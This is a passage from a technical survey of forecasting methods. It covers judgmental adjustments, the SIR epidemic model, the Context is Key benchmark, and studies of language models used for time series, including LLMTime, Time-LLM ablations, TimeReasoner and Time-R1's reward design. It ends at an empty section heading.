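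Many small adjustments were probably based on little information. Among upward adjustments smaller than the median, only 55% at the manufacturers and 36% at the retailer were in the right direction. For downward adjustments larger than the median, the figures were 79% and 82%. In laboratory experiments reviewed in the 2006 paper, people often adjusted forecasts without any new information because they saw patterns in random noise.

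Planners were also too optimistic. Forecasts they had adjusted upward were higher than actual sales 66% of the time at the manufacturers and 83% at the retailer. This may reflect organisational politics as well as misjudgement. In an earlier survey at one multinational, 92% of forecasters thought that such politics influenced their forecasts.

### Models of a mechanism

A structural model describes the process that produces the numbers. A standard example is the SIR model of epidemics, which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick introduced in 1927. It divides a population of $N$ people into $S$ who are susceptible, $I$ who are infected, and $R$ who have recovered and are immune:

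$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and $1/\gamma$ is the average number of days an infection lasts.

Suppose the town has 10,000 people, 10 of them infected, with $\beta = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.2$. At first, the number of infected people grows by about 22% a day. Extending this growth for 40 days gives a forecast of nearly 30,000 infected people, about three times the town's population. The SIR model predicts a peak even though the history contains only growth, because it accounts for the falling number of people left to infect. The number of infected people peaks at about 1,540, and roughly 80% of the town catches the disease before it dies out.

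It can also predict the effects of actions nobody has taken yet. If closing the schools from the start lowered $\beta$ to 0.3, the peak would be about 640. A curve fitted to past case numbers has no parameter like $\beta$ to change.

Early case numbers alone do not determine the model, though. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, early growth is the same 22% a day, but the peak is about 3,000, almost twice as high. To choose between the two models, the forecaster must know whether an infection lasts five days or ten, which a doctor may know from treating patients. The equations can also be wrong, because they assume that everyone mixes evenly and that people don't change their behavior after they hear of an outbreak.

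Splitting a forecast into even two parts can make it less accurate. Armstrong and colleagues describe forecasts of British road deaths that multiply the volume of traffic, which was growing, by the number of deaths per unit of traffic, which was falling. The researchers applied this method to deaths, injuries and accidents, after testing whether each part was as easy to forecast as the total. Splitting reduced the error by 16% where the test supported it. Elsewhere it raised the error by 42%, because errors in the two parts can multiply.

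### The Context is Key benchmark

All three methods need a person to turn knowledge into a code, a number or an equation. An LLM can read the original text instead. Williams and colleagues built the Context is Key benchmark to test whether LLMs use such text, and designed its tasks so that accurate forecasts require it. The benchmark has 355 instances, five for each of its 71 tasks. Most of the numbers come from real series in seven fields, including energy, transport and retail. The researchers wrote the text by hand, and in some tasks they changed the future values to match it. Human reviewers judged the text relevant in 95% of the instances they checked.

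The text contains up to five types of information, shown here with examples from the town.

| Type | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intemporal | Facts that don't change over time | The numbers are electricity demand and can't be negative |
| Future | Coming events or limits | Wednesday is a public holiday |
| Historical | The past beyond what the numbers show | The zeros in March came from a broken meter |
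| Covariate | A related variable | Thursday will reach 35 °C |
| Causal | How the variables affect each other | Heat raises demand because people turn on air conditioning |

An ordinary average would hide much of the effect of text that matters for only a few steps. Williams and colleagues therefore score forecasts with a modified CRPS, the region of interest CRPS:

$$\text{RCRPS} = \alpha\left[\frac{1}{2|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \text{CRPS}_i + \frac{1}{2|\neg\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \notin \mathcal{I}} \text{CRPS}_i + \beta\,\text{CRPS}(v_C, 0)\right]$$

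The set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the steps that the text affects, and $\neg\mathcal{I}$ contains the others. The quantity $v_C$ measures how far a forecast breaks a limit in the text, for example by predicting negative demand. The researchers set $\beta$ to 10 to penalize such violations heavily, and $\alpha$ puts all tasks on a common scale. If the text affects the whole horizon, every step has the same weight.

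For the town, $\mathcal{I}$ contains only Wednesday, which has the same weight as the other six days together. The forecast that copies week 2 misses by 49 on Wednesday and by an average of 3.3 on the other days, so it scores 24.5 + 1.7 = 26.2 before scaling. Treating the holiday as a Sunday lowers the score to 3.2, an improvement of about eightfold, compared with threefold in MASE.

The best model in the original tests was Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's large open model, which received the history and text and wrote out all the future values. It scored 0.159, where lower is better. The foundation models Chronos and Lag-Llama, which can't read text, scored about 0.33, and ARIMA scored 0.475. Llama's score was 67% better with the text than without it. Without text, the LLMs had no clear lead over the numerical models, so most of their advantage came from the text. The smallest LLM, Qwen-2.5-0.5B,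 did worse with the text than without it when prompted the same way.

GPT-4o had the best average rank across tasks, but a few severe failures made its average error score, 0.274, worse than Llama's. Williams and colleagues define a severe failure as a forecast that misses by at least five times the range of the true values, and they cap its score at 5. If all tasks counted equally, failing all five instances of a task would add about 0.07 to the average, so two such tasks could account for the whole gap between GPT-4o and Llama. One of GPT-4o's failures came on a task whose text included numbers in scientific notation. On tasks with causal information, GPT-4o scored 0.858, almost twice the error of ARIMA, which had no text.

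### Newer models and the size of the effect

In *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested later models on the same benchmark. Their averages for older models differ from those originally reported, so only scores from the same study are comparable.

| Model | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.457 | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.509 | 0.114 |
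| GPT-5.2 | 0.504 | 0.271 |
| Chronos | 0.492 | Cannot read text |

Llama-3.1-405B scored 0.173 with text in this study, so two of the three newer models beat it. Without text, the three LLMs were about as accurate as Chronos. These LLMs all date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors are probably better.

To find out why models fail when they have the text, Ashok and colleagues also asked each model to explain how the text should affect the forecast before giving any numbers. They compared each explanation with a correct one that human reviewers had approved, and counted a forecast as improved if the text at least halved the error in the affected window. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, giving both a correct explanation and an improved forecast on 75% of tasks.

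In many of the remaining cases, models explained the effect correctly but didn't improve the forecast enough. The researchers call this the "execution gap". Wrong explanations became much rarer as models got larger, but the gap remained even in the largest. Models have the same difficulty as the planners, since a model can correctly write that demand will fall on Wednesday and still lower its forecast by far too little.

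Seeing a past case can help a model estimate the size. Adding one solved example of the same type of task to the prompt reduced GPT-4o's error by 48% and Llama-3.1-405B's by 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve, perhaps because it already estimated the sizes well.

### Text that may not help

The Context is Key benchmark shows what LLMs can do with essential text, but it doesn't measure how often such text is available. *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) describes the benchmark as deliberately adversarial to number-only forecasters, because the numerical history alone is insufficient.

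The advantage is less clear on broader collections. In *Beyond Numerical Time Series*, Chen (2026) compared many kinds of forecaster and found that number-only foundation models ranked best overall. Text improved all four models tested with and without it, but text that was incorrect or from the wrong time made forecasts worse. In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of real series with automatically collected text and found that many methods that do well on earlier benchmarks may fail. Simple combinations of forecasts that used the text could still beat strong baselines.

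Forecasters usually have to find relevant text before they can use it. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) hid the useful facts for 279 tasks in a collection of 10,342 documents and had AI research agents look for them. The collection included misleading documents, many of which look relevant but describe, for example, the right quantity in the wrong period. Forecasts improved substantially when the forecaster received the correct facts. But most agents found less than 5% of those facts, and more than 70% of their citations were to misleading documents. Some forecasts were worse with the agents' findings than with no text.

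### DoubleCast and its training data

Researchers have also built multimodal forecasters, which combine a network for numbers with one for text. These often fail to beat models that use numbers alone. Zheng, Marcotte and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting*, suspected that the data were part of the cause. Large datasets often pair series with news or reports from the web without any check that the text helps predict the numbers. A model is unlikely to learn to use text from examples where it rarely matters, and testing on such examples can't show whether the model has learned.

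They therefore generated text for existing series.

1. Llama-3.3-70B received both the history and the true future, and wrote a plausible scenario to help predict how the series would change.
2. An LLM checked that the scenario mentioned the right variable and made sense for it.
3. GPT-5.2 forecast the series with and without the scenario. The researchers kept the scenario only if it lowered CRPS.

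The result, CAF-7M, has about 7.4 million training examples and 904 test examples. The third step was too expensive to run on the training data, so only the test examples went through it, where it made a large difference. On the harder examples that failed this check, giving models the text made their forecasts worse, and not only for GPT-5.2. Including those examples in the test could have suggested that the models couldn't use text, when the problem was the text itself.

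Zheng and colleagues then trained DoubleCast, which adds a language model, Qwen3-14B, to the first version of Chronos. Qwen3-14B converts the scenario into vectors, and extra attention layers let Chronos use them as it produces each forecast value. The table gives CRPS on the test examples. Hard examples are those on which Chronos alone had a MASE above 1.5.

| Forecaster | All | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
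| Chronos, no text | 0.278 | 0.304 | 0.247 |
| DoubleCast | 0.231 | 0.251 | 0.204 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted with text | 0.217 | 0.212 | 0.223 |
| TimeLLM, trained on CAF-7M | 0.501 | 0.428 | 0.587 |

DoubleCast's error was 17% lower than that of Chronos, and it did better on 71% of the examples. GPT-5.2 did better still, but it had an advantage because it helped select the test examples. When the researchers gave DoubleCast the text from a different example, its error rose by 26.5%, which made it slightly worse than Chronos. So the improvement came from the text's content, not just from extra training.

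Good data weren't enough, however. TimeLLM, an earlier multimodal design, was trained on the same examples but apparently didn't learn to use the text. Its error fell by 8% when the researchers removed the text.

The gains were smaller on real data. Without further training, DoubleCast's error was 3 to 5% lower than Chronos's on a traffic dataset and 1 to 2% lower on electricity use, but 23 to 38% higher on solar power. Those forecasts covered 96 steps, but DoubleCast had trained on at most 64, so it had to forecast in two stages and use the same text for both. After training on the real datasets, it beat Chronos in 11 of 12 settings.

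The results on CAF-7M suggest that a model can learn to use text, but they don't show how much text would help in practice. The scenarios were written by an LLM that had seen the future values, so they are cleaner and more relevant than most news. Zheng and colleagues also warn that DoubleCast can misplace an effect in time. In the town example, it might spread the holiday's dip over Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, making all three forecasts wrong.

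### When outside knowledge helps

Outside knowledge can improve a forecast only if it contains information missing from the history and the forecaster uses it to adjust the forecast by about the right amount at the right time. The first requirement explains why causal forces didn't help when the coders disagreed about them, and why unchecked text often doesn't help multimodal models. The retailer's planners and the LLMs with an execution gap had trouble making the right adjustment.

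The two requirements can conflict, because news of an unprecedented event adds the most information, but the history contains no similar event whose effect could be measured. For example, to forecast the drop in electricity use when the town's largest factory closes, a forecaster also has to know how much the factory uses.

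## Language models used as pattern recognisers

An LLM can read a notice about a holiday or a factory, but the first LLM forecasters worked mostly from numbers and wrote no reasoning. Some represented the history as a string of digits and continued it. Others passed patches of the series through a pretrained language model, with a newly trained output layer producing the forecast.

### Continuing a string of digits

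*Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi et al., 2023) introduced LLMTime, which treats forecasting as predicting the next token of a text. The main difficulty is how LLMs split numbers into tokens. GPT-3 splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing a single digit can change the whole split. LLMTime therefore puts spaces between the digits so each becomes its own token. It also separates time steps with commas, keeps a fixed number of decimal places and drops the decimal point.

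| Series | Text given to the model |
|---|---|
| 0.123, 1.23, 12.3, 123.0 | 1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0 , 1 2 3 0 0 |
| The town's week 2, without decimals | 1 0 4 , 1 0 4 , 1 0 4 , 1 0 4 , 1 0 4 , 6 2 , 5 2 |

The way numbers are formatted matters a good deal. LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, already split numbers into digits, and adding spaces between the digits made its forecasts worse.

LLMTime also rescales the series first, so that large values don't use up tokens. It then samples about 20 continuations and takes the median at each step as the point forecast. Because the model chooses one digit at a time, its samples can form almost any distribution, including one with two separate peaks, which a forecaster that assumes a bell curve can't represent. For example, if the model gives the first digit of Wednesday's demand a 60% chance of being 1 and a 40% chance of being 5, the samples can cluster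 near 104 and near 52, with none near 78.

Gruver and colleagues tested GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 on 29 datasets across three collections. Without any training on these series, their method, LLMTime, had the lowest or second-lowest average absolute error on each collection, compared with methods that included ARIMA and neural networks trained for the task. However, the comparison covered only methods available by 2023. In their 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not establish that LLMs extrapolate numbers more accurately than specialised forecasters.

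Gruver and colleagues explain LLMTime's success in terms of patterns. LLMs tend to repeat themselves, which is useful for forecasting seasonal data. A model can continue 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6 with 1.0 without knowing any arithmetic. Zhang and Gilpin's parroting algorithm does the same kind of copying, and induction heads could do it too. To continue a trend such as 0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4, the model only has to add 1.4. GPT-3 had more trouble when it had to combine patterns.

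Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Time Series Forecasting with LLMs*, found further signs of copying when they used the same encoding with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models. Across ten datasets, GPT-4's percentage error correlated at −0.68 with the strength of the seasonal pattern, so it did better on strongly seasonal series, but at only −0.02 with the strength of the trend. When they added noise to one tenth of the history at a time, noise near the end worsened the forecasts most, and on some strongly seasonal series noise in the first 80% made almost no difference. A forecaster that copies the last cycle or two would behave this way.

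GPT-4 is better than GPT-3 at language tasks, but its forecasts were worse, with a larger CRPS. Gruver and colleagues attribute this partly to how GPT-4 handles digits and partly to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. They also gave GPT-4 the code for several functions and a set of values, and asked which function had produced the values. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it did much better than chance. It was still better at continuing the patterns than at identifying them, so the ability to extend a series did not depend on being able to describe it.

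### Passing patches through a language model

The second approach uses the LLM's layers but not its ability to write. The usual steps are as follows.

1. Normalise the series and cut it into patches.
2. Turn each patch into a vector of the same length as the vectors the LLM uses for words.
3. Pass these vectors through the LLM's layers.
4. Feed the result to a linear layer, which outputs all the future values at once.

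The LLM never reaches its normal last step of choosing a next word, so there is no text to inspect.

*One Fits All* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2023) adapts GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to time series. It leaves the attention and feed-forward layers as they were after training on text. Training on the series adjusts only smaller parts, such as the vectors that mark each patch's position, and the new input and output layers. Zhou and colleagues found that the attention layers behave much like principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises data by its main directions of variation. This similarity may explain why layers trained on text can process numbers at all, and the explanation does not involve any knowledge of what words mean.

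Time-LLM, from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TIME-LLM*, uses the much larger Llama-7B and leaves it entirely unchanged. To make patches resemble words, it learns a small set of vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, called text prototypes, by combining the LLM's own word vectors. Attention then rewrites each patch as a weighted mixture of them. Leaving out some learned projections, the rewritten patch is

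$$\tilde{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} a_j e_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{K} a_j = 1$$

where the weight $a_j$ is larger the better prototype $j$ matches the patch. A patch that rises briefly and then falls might become 0.3 of a prototype for "short up" and 0.7 of one for "steady down", although nothing in the training forces the prototypes to have such readable meanings. Time-LLM also puts a written prompt before the patches. The prompt describes the dataset, states the task and lists statistics such as the minimum, the median and the direction of the trend. Jin and colleagues say that this draws on the LLM's reasoning ability.

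*CALF* (2024) treats each variable's whole history as one token and runs two copies of GPT-2 side by side. The first receives a version of the series expressed through word vectors. The second receives the series itself and has a small set of added trainable weights. Training pushes the two copies towards similar internal states and outputs, but only the second makes the final forecast.

Researchers still use this kind of design. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) passes patches through an unchanged GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and trains only small layers around it.

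### Removing the language model

If the LLM helps, forecasts should get worse without it. Tan, Merrill and colleagues tested this in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) using ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system. They reran OneFitsAll, Time-LLM and CALF, then built three reduced versions of each. The first removes the LLM and sends the input vectors straight to the output layer. The second replaces the LLM with a single attention layer, and the third replaces it with a single transformer block. Both replacements start from random weights and learn from the series.

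The thirteen datasets include electricity use, road traffic, flu cases, exchange rates and taxi rides. Each method has 26 comparisons, one for mean absolute error and one for mean squared error on each dataset. At least one ablation did better than Time-LLM in all 26, better than CALF in 22, and better than OneFitsAll in 19. The table shows the mean absolute error of Time-LLM and its ablations on five of the datasets.

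| Dataset | Time-LLM | No LLM | One attention layer | One transformer block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (hourly part of ETT) | 0.432 | 0.419 | 0.437 | 0.439 |
| Weather | 0.270 | 0.272 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Traffic | 0.281 | 0.295 | 0.276 | 0.275 |
| Electricity | 0.259 | 0.269 | 0.260 | 0.254 |
| Covid deaths | 0.089 | 0.080 | 0.058 | 0.054 |

The counts somewhat favour the ablations, because each method had to beat the best of three rivals. Taken alone, the version with no LLM beat Time-LLM in 16 comparisons and lost in 9. The version with one transformer block won 19 and lost 5. That is still a poor result for Time-LLM, which has about 6.6 billion parameters, compared with a few hundred thousand for the one-block version.

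A more serious reason for doubt is that Tan and colleagues got higher errors when they reran Time-LLM than Jin and colleagues originally published. The published mean squared errors are lower than those of the best ablation on six of the eight datasets they cover. Tan and colleagues used the original code and settings for the full methods, but adjusted the learning rate or batch size for some ablations. A better-tuned Time-LLM might therefore have outperformed the ablations in some of the comparisons. This objection applies less to CALF, whose rerun errors nearly match the published ones.

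Four further tests looked for a contribution that average accuracy might hide.

Tan and colleagues tested whether training on text mattered by giving CALF's GPT-2 random weights and training it on the series from scratch. Across eight datasets and two error measures, this version had the lowest error in 8 of the 16 comparisons. The pretrained version had the lowest error in 5 without further training and in 3 with it.

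Shuffling the history tests whether an LLM brings a special grasp of order from its training on text. If it does, shuffling should raise its error more than it raises the errors of the ablations. On ETTh1, shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and the errors of its ablations by 50 to 56%. Most other results were similarly mixed. On the flu data, however, Time-LLM's error rose by 99% and those of its ablations by 73 to 77%, so Time-LLM did depend more on order there.

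Pretraining often helps most when data are scarce, so another test used only 10% of each training set. Time-LLM performed about as well with its LLM as without it, while the ablated versions of CALF outperformed the full model in 12 of 14 comparisons.

The last test measured training and forecasting time. Training Time-LLM on the Weather dataset took 3,003 minutes, or about 50 hours, compared with about 2 minutes for its ablations. Time-LLM also took 28 times as long to produce a forecast. The difference was much smaller for OneFitsAll and CALF, which use GPT-2.

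Tan and colleagues also built a forecaster from patches and one attention layer, and it performed about as well as the LLM-based methods. So much of those methods' accuracy seems to come from the patches and the layers around the LLM. Tan and colleagues recommend work on tasks that combine time series with text, and do not conclude that LLMs are useless for time series.

### A larger study with many datasets

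Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that such tests are too narrow. Methods like Time-LLM usually train on one dataset and forecast later values from it, which gives an LLM little chance to transfer what it has learned. Qiu and colleagues instead trained each model on 55 datasets together, then tested it on held-out parts of ten of these and on seven datasets not used in training. The 62 datasets contain more than 8 billion observations. The language model was a complete GPT-2, whereas many earlier methods kept only its first few layers.

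One study compared two ways to connect numbers to a language model. Pre-alignment rewrites the patches as mixtures of word vectors before they enter the LLM, as Time-LLM does, and leaves the LLM unchanged. Post-alignment feeds the patch vectors directly into the LLM alongside a written prompt and trains the LLM's weights to use them. Pre-alignment had the lower average absolute error on 14 of the 17 test datasets.

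For each strategy, they also trained a version with random weights in place of the pretrained ones and a version with no LLM. With pre-alignment, where the LLM's weights stay fixed, the pretrained LLM beat both alternatives on 6 of the 10 familiar datasets and 6 of the 7 unseen ones. With post-alignment, where the weights can change, it beat both on 7 of the familiar datasets and 5 of the unseen ones. The table gives the mean squared error on the unseen datasets, with pre-alignment in the first three columns of numbers and post-alignment in the last two.

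| Unseen dataset | Pretrained, fixed | Random, fixed | No LLM | Pretrained, trainable | Random, trainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power | 1.015 | 1.655 | 1.447 | 0.963 | 1.324 |
| Solar power | 0.228 | 0.293 | 0.287 | 0.274 | 0.297 |
| Air quality | 0.612 | 0.679 | 0.638 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
| Sap flow (CzenLan) | 0.274 | 0.342 | 0.311 | 0.288 | 0.301 |
| Sap flow (ZafNoo) | 0.547 | 0.548 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.574 |
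| NASDAQ shares | 0.735 | 1.955 | 1.854 | 0.749 | 0.793 |
| Road traffic (PEMS) | 0.256 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.291 | 0.266 |

The fixed random network is a weak control. *Frozen in Time* (2025) describes a transformer block of this kind as a random mixing of its inputs that never adapts, although trainable layers after it can learn to use the mixture. In Qiu and colleagues' system, the version with the random network had a higher average absolute error than the version with no LLM on all 17 datasets. Beating this control therefore shows only that pretrained weights do less harm than random ones.

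A random network that can learn from the series is a fairer comparison, and pretraining has less benefit over it. On NASDAQ, pretraining lowered the error by 62% compared with the fixed random network, but by only 6% compared with the trainable one. Compared with the trainable network, pretraining also lowered the error by 3 to 8% on three other unseen datasets and by 27% on wind power, but raised it on the remaining two. Tan and colleagues' results for CALF are similar. With fixed weights, the pretrained model beat the random one in 14 of 16 comparisons, but a randomly initialised model with trainable weights did best overall.

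The version with no LLM has a different weakness as a control, because the input and output networks that remain may be too small to learn from 55 datasets at once. Qiu and colleagues did not try replacing the LLM with one transformer block, the substitute that did so well against Time-LLM.

The pre-aligned model also had lower errors than the first version of Chronos on all seven unseen datasets, and lower errors than the first version of Moirai on five of them. Both are early time series foundation models, so these results don't show how the pre-aligned model would compare with Chronos-2 or TimesFM-3.

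### Routing and prompts

Even with the pretrained LLM in place, not every patch may need it. Qiu and colleagues added a router, a small network that sends each patch either through the LLM or around it. The router gives the two paths scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, adds random noise $g_1$ and $g_2$, and picks the path with the higher total. Training by gradients can't work through such an all-or-nothing choice, so it uses a smooth approximation:

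$$p_i = \frac{e^{(z_i + g_i)/\tau}}{e^{(z_1 + g_1)/\tau} + e^{(z_2 + g_2)/\tau}}$$

If one total is 1 and the other 0, the higher one gets a weight of 0.73 at $\tau = 1$ and almost exactly 1 at $\tau = 0.1$. Lowering $\tau$ during training therefore shifts nearly all the weight to the higher total.

With pre-alignment, the router sent only 14 to 21% of patches through the pretrained LLM on ETTh1, ETTm1, Traffic and Electricity, the same four familiar datasets on which the model did better with no LLM. It sent 59 to 73% on the other six and 65 to 84% on the unseen datasets. When the LLM had random weights, the share on unseen datasets fell to between 14 and 26%.

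Qiu and colleagues link these choices to how much a series' values drift over time. The four datasets that mostly bypassed the LLM drift little, and on synthetic series pretraining helped more as they increased the drift. But training rewards the router for choosing the path with the lower error, so its choices should roughly agree with the ablations and are not independent confirmation. A penalty also pulled the overall share sent through the LLM towards 50%, and all experiments used the same random seed.

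Written prompts made a clearer difference. With pre-alignment, including the prompt lowered the average mean squared error from 0.488 to 0.471 on familiar datasets, and from 0.673 to 0.524 on unseen ones. A newer and larger language model, Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion parameters, did no better than GPT-2 when both had the prompt. The prompt describes the dataset and lists the minimum, maximum and median of the recent history, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model benefits from learning that the numbers are wind measurements, for example, or from the three statistics.

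### Why the two studies disagree

The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Tan and colleagues' thirteen datasets include all ten of Qiu and colleagues' familiar ones, and on four of those ten, Qiu and colleagues also found that the pre-aligned model did better without the LLM.

On the other six, the difference probably comes from what each model had to learn. One attention layer may be enough to capture the regularities of a single dataset such as Weather, but a model trained on 55 datasets has to handle exchange rates and road traffic with the same weights, which gives a large network more to learn. The error levels fit this explanation. The best ablations of Time-LLM, trained on each dataset separately, had mean squared errors of 0.345 on ETTh2, 0.252 on ETTm2 and 0.224 on Weather. Qiu and colleagues' pretrained model had 0.348, 0.252 and 0.225. The comparison is rough because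 the training set-ups differ, but the LLM seems to have helped one general model reach the accuracy of small specialised models.

The case for using a pretrained LLM is strongest on unseen data, which Tan and colleagues did not test. A company with years of data on one series has little reason to pay for an LLM in its forecaster. A company that needs forecasts for a new series might benefit from one, though it could also use a time series foundation model.

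### What these results mean for reasoning

Neither Tan and colleagues' study nor Qiu and colleagues' tested whether LLMs can reason about time series, although the first could be read as evidence that they can't and the second as evidence that they can. The usual benchmarks contain no news of coming events, and the prompts repeat the same description of a dataset for every forecast. Even an LLM that understood how holidays affect electricity demand would not have been told that one was coming, so removing the LLM could leave the forecast error unchanged.

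A test of reasoning would have to supply such a fact and then change it. Time-LLM's prompt could in principle include a notice, but Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that the model doesn't learn to use text even when trained on relevant examples.

A benefit from pretraining doesn't imply reasoning either. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that copying circuits formed on text could also work on numbers, which would give a pretrained network a head start on an unfamiliar series of wind measurements. Given the town's fourteen values, the same network could continue the weekly cycle very accurately and still forecast 108 for the holiday.

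## Language models that reason step by step before forecasting

An LLM that only continues the town's numbers does not account for the holiday. One that first writes about the dates, the weekly cycle and what the numbers measure might account for it and lower Wednesday's forecast. Researchers have tried to produce this reasoning by prompting large reasoning models and by training small ones. They have also compared forecasts made with and without written steps, and found that the steps sometimes make the forecast worse.

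### TimeReasoner

In *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?*, Wang and colleagues tested how well a reasoning model forecasts without training on the task. Their method, TimeReasoner, prompts the open model DeepSeek-R1 with the past values in their original units, the date and time of each value, and a description of what the series measures. For the town, the prompt would list each day's date beside its demand, and the date alone might be enough for a model to recognise a public holiday.

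They tried three reasoning strategies.

- One-shot: the model writes one trace and then gives the whole forecast.
- Decoupled: within a single response, the model writes part of its reasoning, reviews it, and continues.
- Rollout: the model forecasts part of the horizon, then reads its own forecast as context for the next part.

With 96 steps of history, rollout had the lowest error for horizons of 48 and 96 steps, and decoupled reasoning had the lowest for 144 and 192. Rollout predicts each part of the forecast using its earlier predictions, so errors accumulate, as they do in TimesFM-2.5.

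The main test used ten datasets, and for most of them the models forecast 96 steps from the previous 96. The 2026 final version of the study keeps the 2025 preprint's results and adds comparisons with the foundation models Chronos, Moirai and MOMENT. The table gives mean squared errors in each dataset's own units, so errors can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | TimeReasoner | Best other method |
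|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 5.45 | 6.82 (Time-LLM) |
| ETTh2 | 8.60 | 9.72 (OneFitsAll) |
| ETTm1 | 14.43 | 12.74 (iTransformer) |
| ETTm2 | 6.44 | 5.58 (TimeXer) |
| Air quality, Wanliu | 11,306 | 12,529 (PatchTST) |
| Air quality, Shunyi | 12,875 | 15,596 (MOMENT) |
| Wind | 1,557 | 1,600 (iTransformer) |
| Exchange rates | 0.0009 | 0.0008 (Moirai) |
| NASDAQ shares | 0.0008 | 0.0006 (MOMENT) |
| VitalDB (a medical series) | 79.5 | 50.3 (Chronos) |

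TimeReasoner had the lowest error on five of the ten datasets. Its error was 20% lower than Time-LLM's on ETTh1, but on VitalDB it was more than 50% higher than those of Chronos and PatchTST, which scored 50.7. The overall result is good for a model with no forecasting training, since rivals such as PatchTST and iTransformer had trained on earlier parts of the same series. But it doesn't show that reasoning was responsible, because the comparison didn't include the same LLM answering without a reasoning trace. Some of these public series may also have been in DeepSeek-R1's training data.

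### What TimeReasoner's forecasts depended on

Accuracy depended heavily on the form of the prompt. Rescaling the past values with RevIN, a common normalisation method for neural forecasters, raised the error on ETTh1 from 5.45 to 122. Removing the timestamps raised the ETTh1 error to 25.31 and roughly doubled the error on Wind, while removing the description of the series raised the ETTh1 error only to 7.88. The timestamps probably help because an LLM easily miscounts positions in a list of 96 numbers and can use the timestamps to find the value for the same hour the day before.

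The tests with missing values fit this explanation. When Wang and colleagues deleted some of the past values from the list, error rose by 74% on ETTh1 and 72% on ETTm1. When they marked each gap with "None" instead, error rose by only 21% and 3%. Filling the gaps by drawing a straight line between the neighbouring values limited the increases to 6% and 2%.

With the horizon fixed at 96 steps, error fell as the history grew, then rose again as it grew further. Zhang and Gilpin's copying rule, by contrast, should keep improving with more history. An LLM has to find the useful part of a long list by itself, and older values can make its forecast worse.

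Wang and colleagues sorted forecasts for ETTh1 and ETTh2 by the length of their reasoning traces and found that those with the longest traces were mostly among the least accurate. Forecasts with short traces varied in accuracy, and some were among the best. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning makes forecasts worse, since a confusing series could cause both a long trace and a bad forecast.

The choice of LLM also mattered. On exchange rates and NASDAQ shares, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 did best of six models, while GPT-5-Thinking did worse than both versions of DeepSeek-R1. According to the researchers, GPT-5-Thinking often used simple rules, such as extending a straight line or repeating the average, and made less use of the details of the history. A model can therefore write out its reasoning and still apply a cruder rule than exponential smoothing.

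The reasoning traces usually describe the trend and the cycle, compare a few forecasting methods, and then note the weaknesses of the chosen one. Wang and colleagues found four common failures: flattened peaks, the right shape at the wrong time, stretches copied unchanged from the history, and forecasts that collapse to a nearly constant value. Foundation models also copy the history and flatten peaks, so writing steps first doesn't prevent the typical errors of pattern recognition.

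### How Time-R1 learns

A company may not want to send its data to a large outside model for every forecast. Zhou and colleagues therefore created Time-R1 by training a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to reason about time series.

The first of the two training stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given texts. DeepSeek-R1 took its most accurate attempt at each series and rewrote the trace to fit the true outcome. Qwen then learned to imitate 3,000 of these traces in a single pass.

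The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own traces and forecasts, each attempt gets a score that is a weighted sum of several rewards, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

The format reward is 0 if the forecast has the required markers around it and −1 if it doesn't. The length reward encourages the model to write out the whole horizon. If it gives $L_a$ values where $L_g$ are needed, the reward is

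$$r_{\text{length}} = 0.1 \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{L_a}{L_g}\right)$$

The main accuracy reward depends on the mean squared error, which the researchers calculate after normalising the forecast and the true values:

$$r_{\text{MSE}} = 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\,\text{MSE}}}\right)$$

A perfect forecast, with an error of 0, scores 1.00. An error of 1 scores 0.24, an error of 2 scores 0.04, and an error of 3 scores less than 0.01. Improving a decent forecast therefore raises the score a lot, while making a terrible forecast slightly better adds almost nothing. If the normalised series has a variance of 1, a flat line at its average has an error of about 1, so it scores about a quarter of the maximum despite being uninformative.

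Two further rewards use the same kind of curve after splitting the forecast and the outcome into trend and seasonality and comparing each part. The last reward counts peaks and troughs that the forecast places at about the right time:

$$r_{\text{shape}} = 0.2\,\frac{\text{peaks found}}{\text{true peaks}} + 0.2\,\frac{\text{troughs found}}{\text{true troughs}}$$

A forecast that finds three of four peaks and two of four troughs earns 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. A flat line has no peaks, so this scoring makes it a less attractive forecast.

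### The GRIP sampling method

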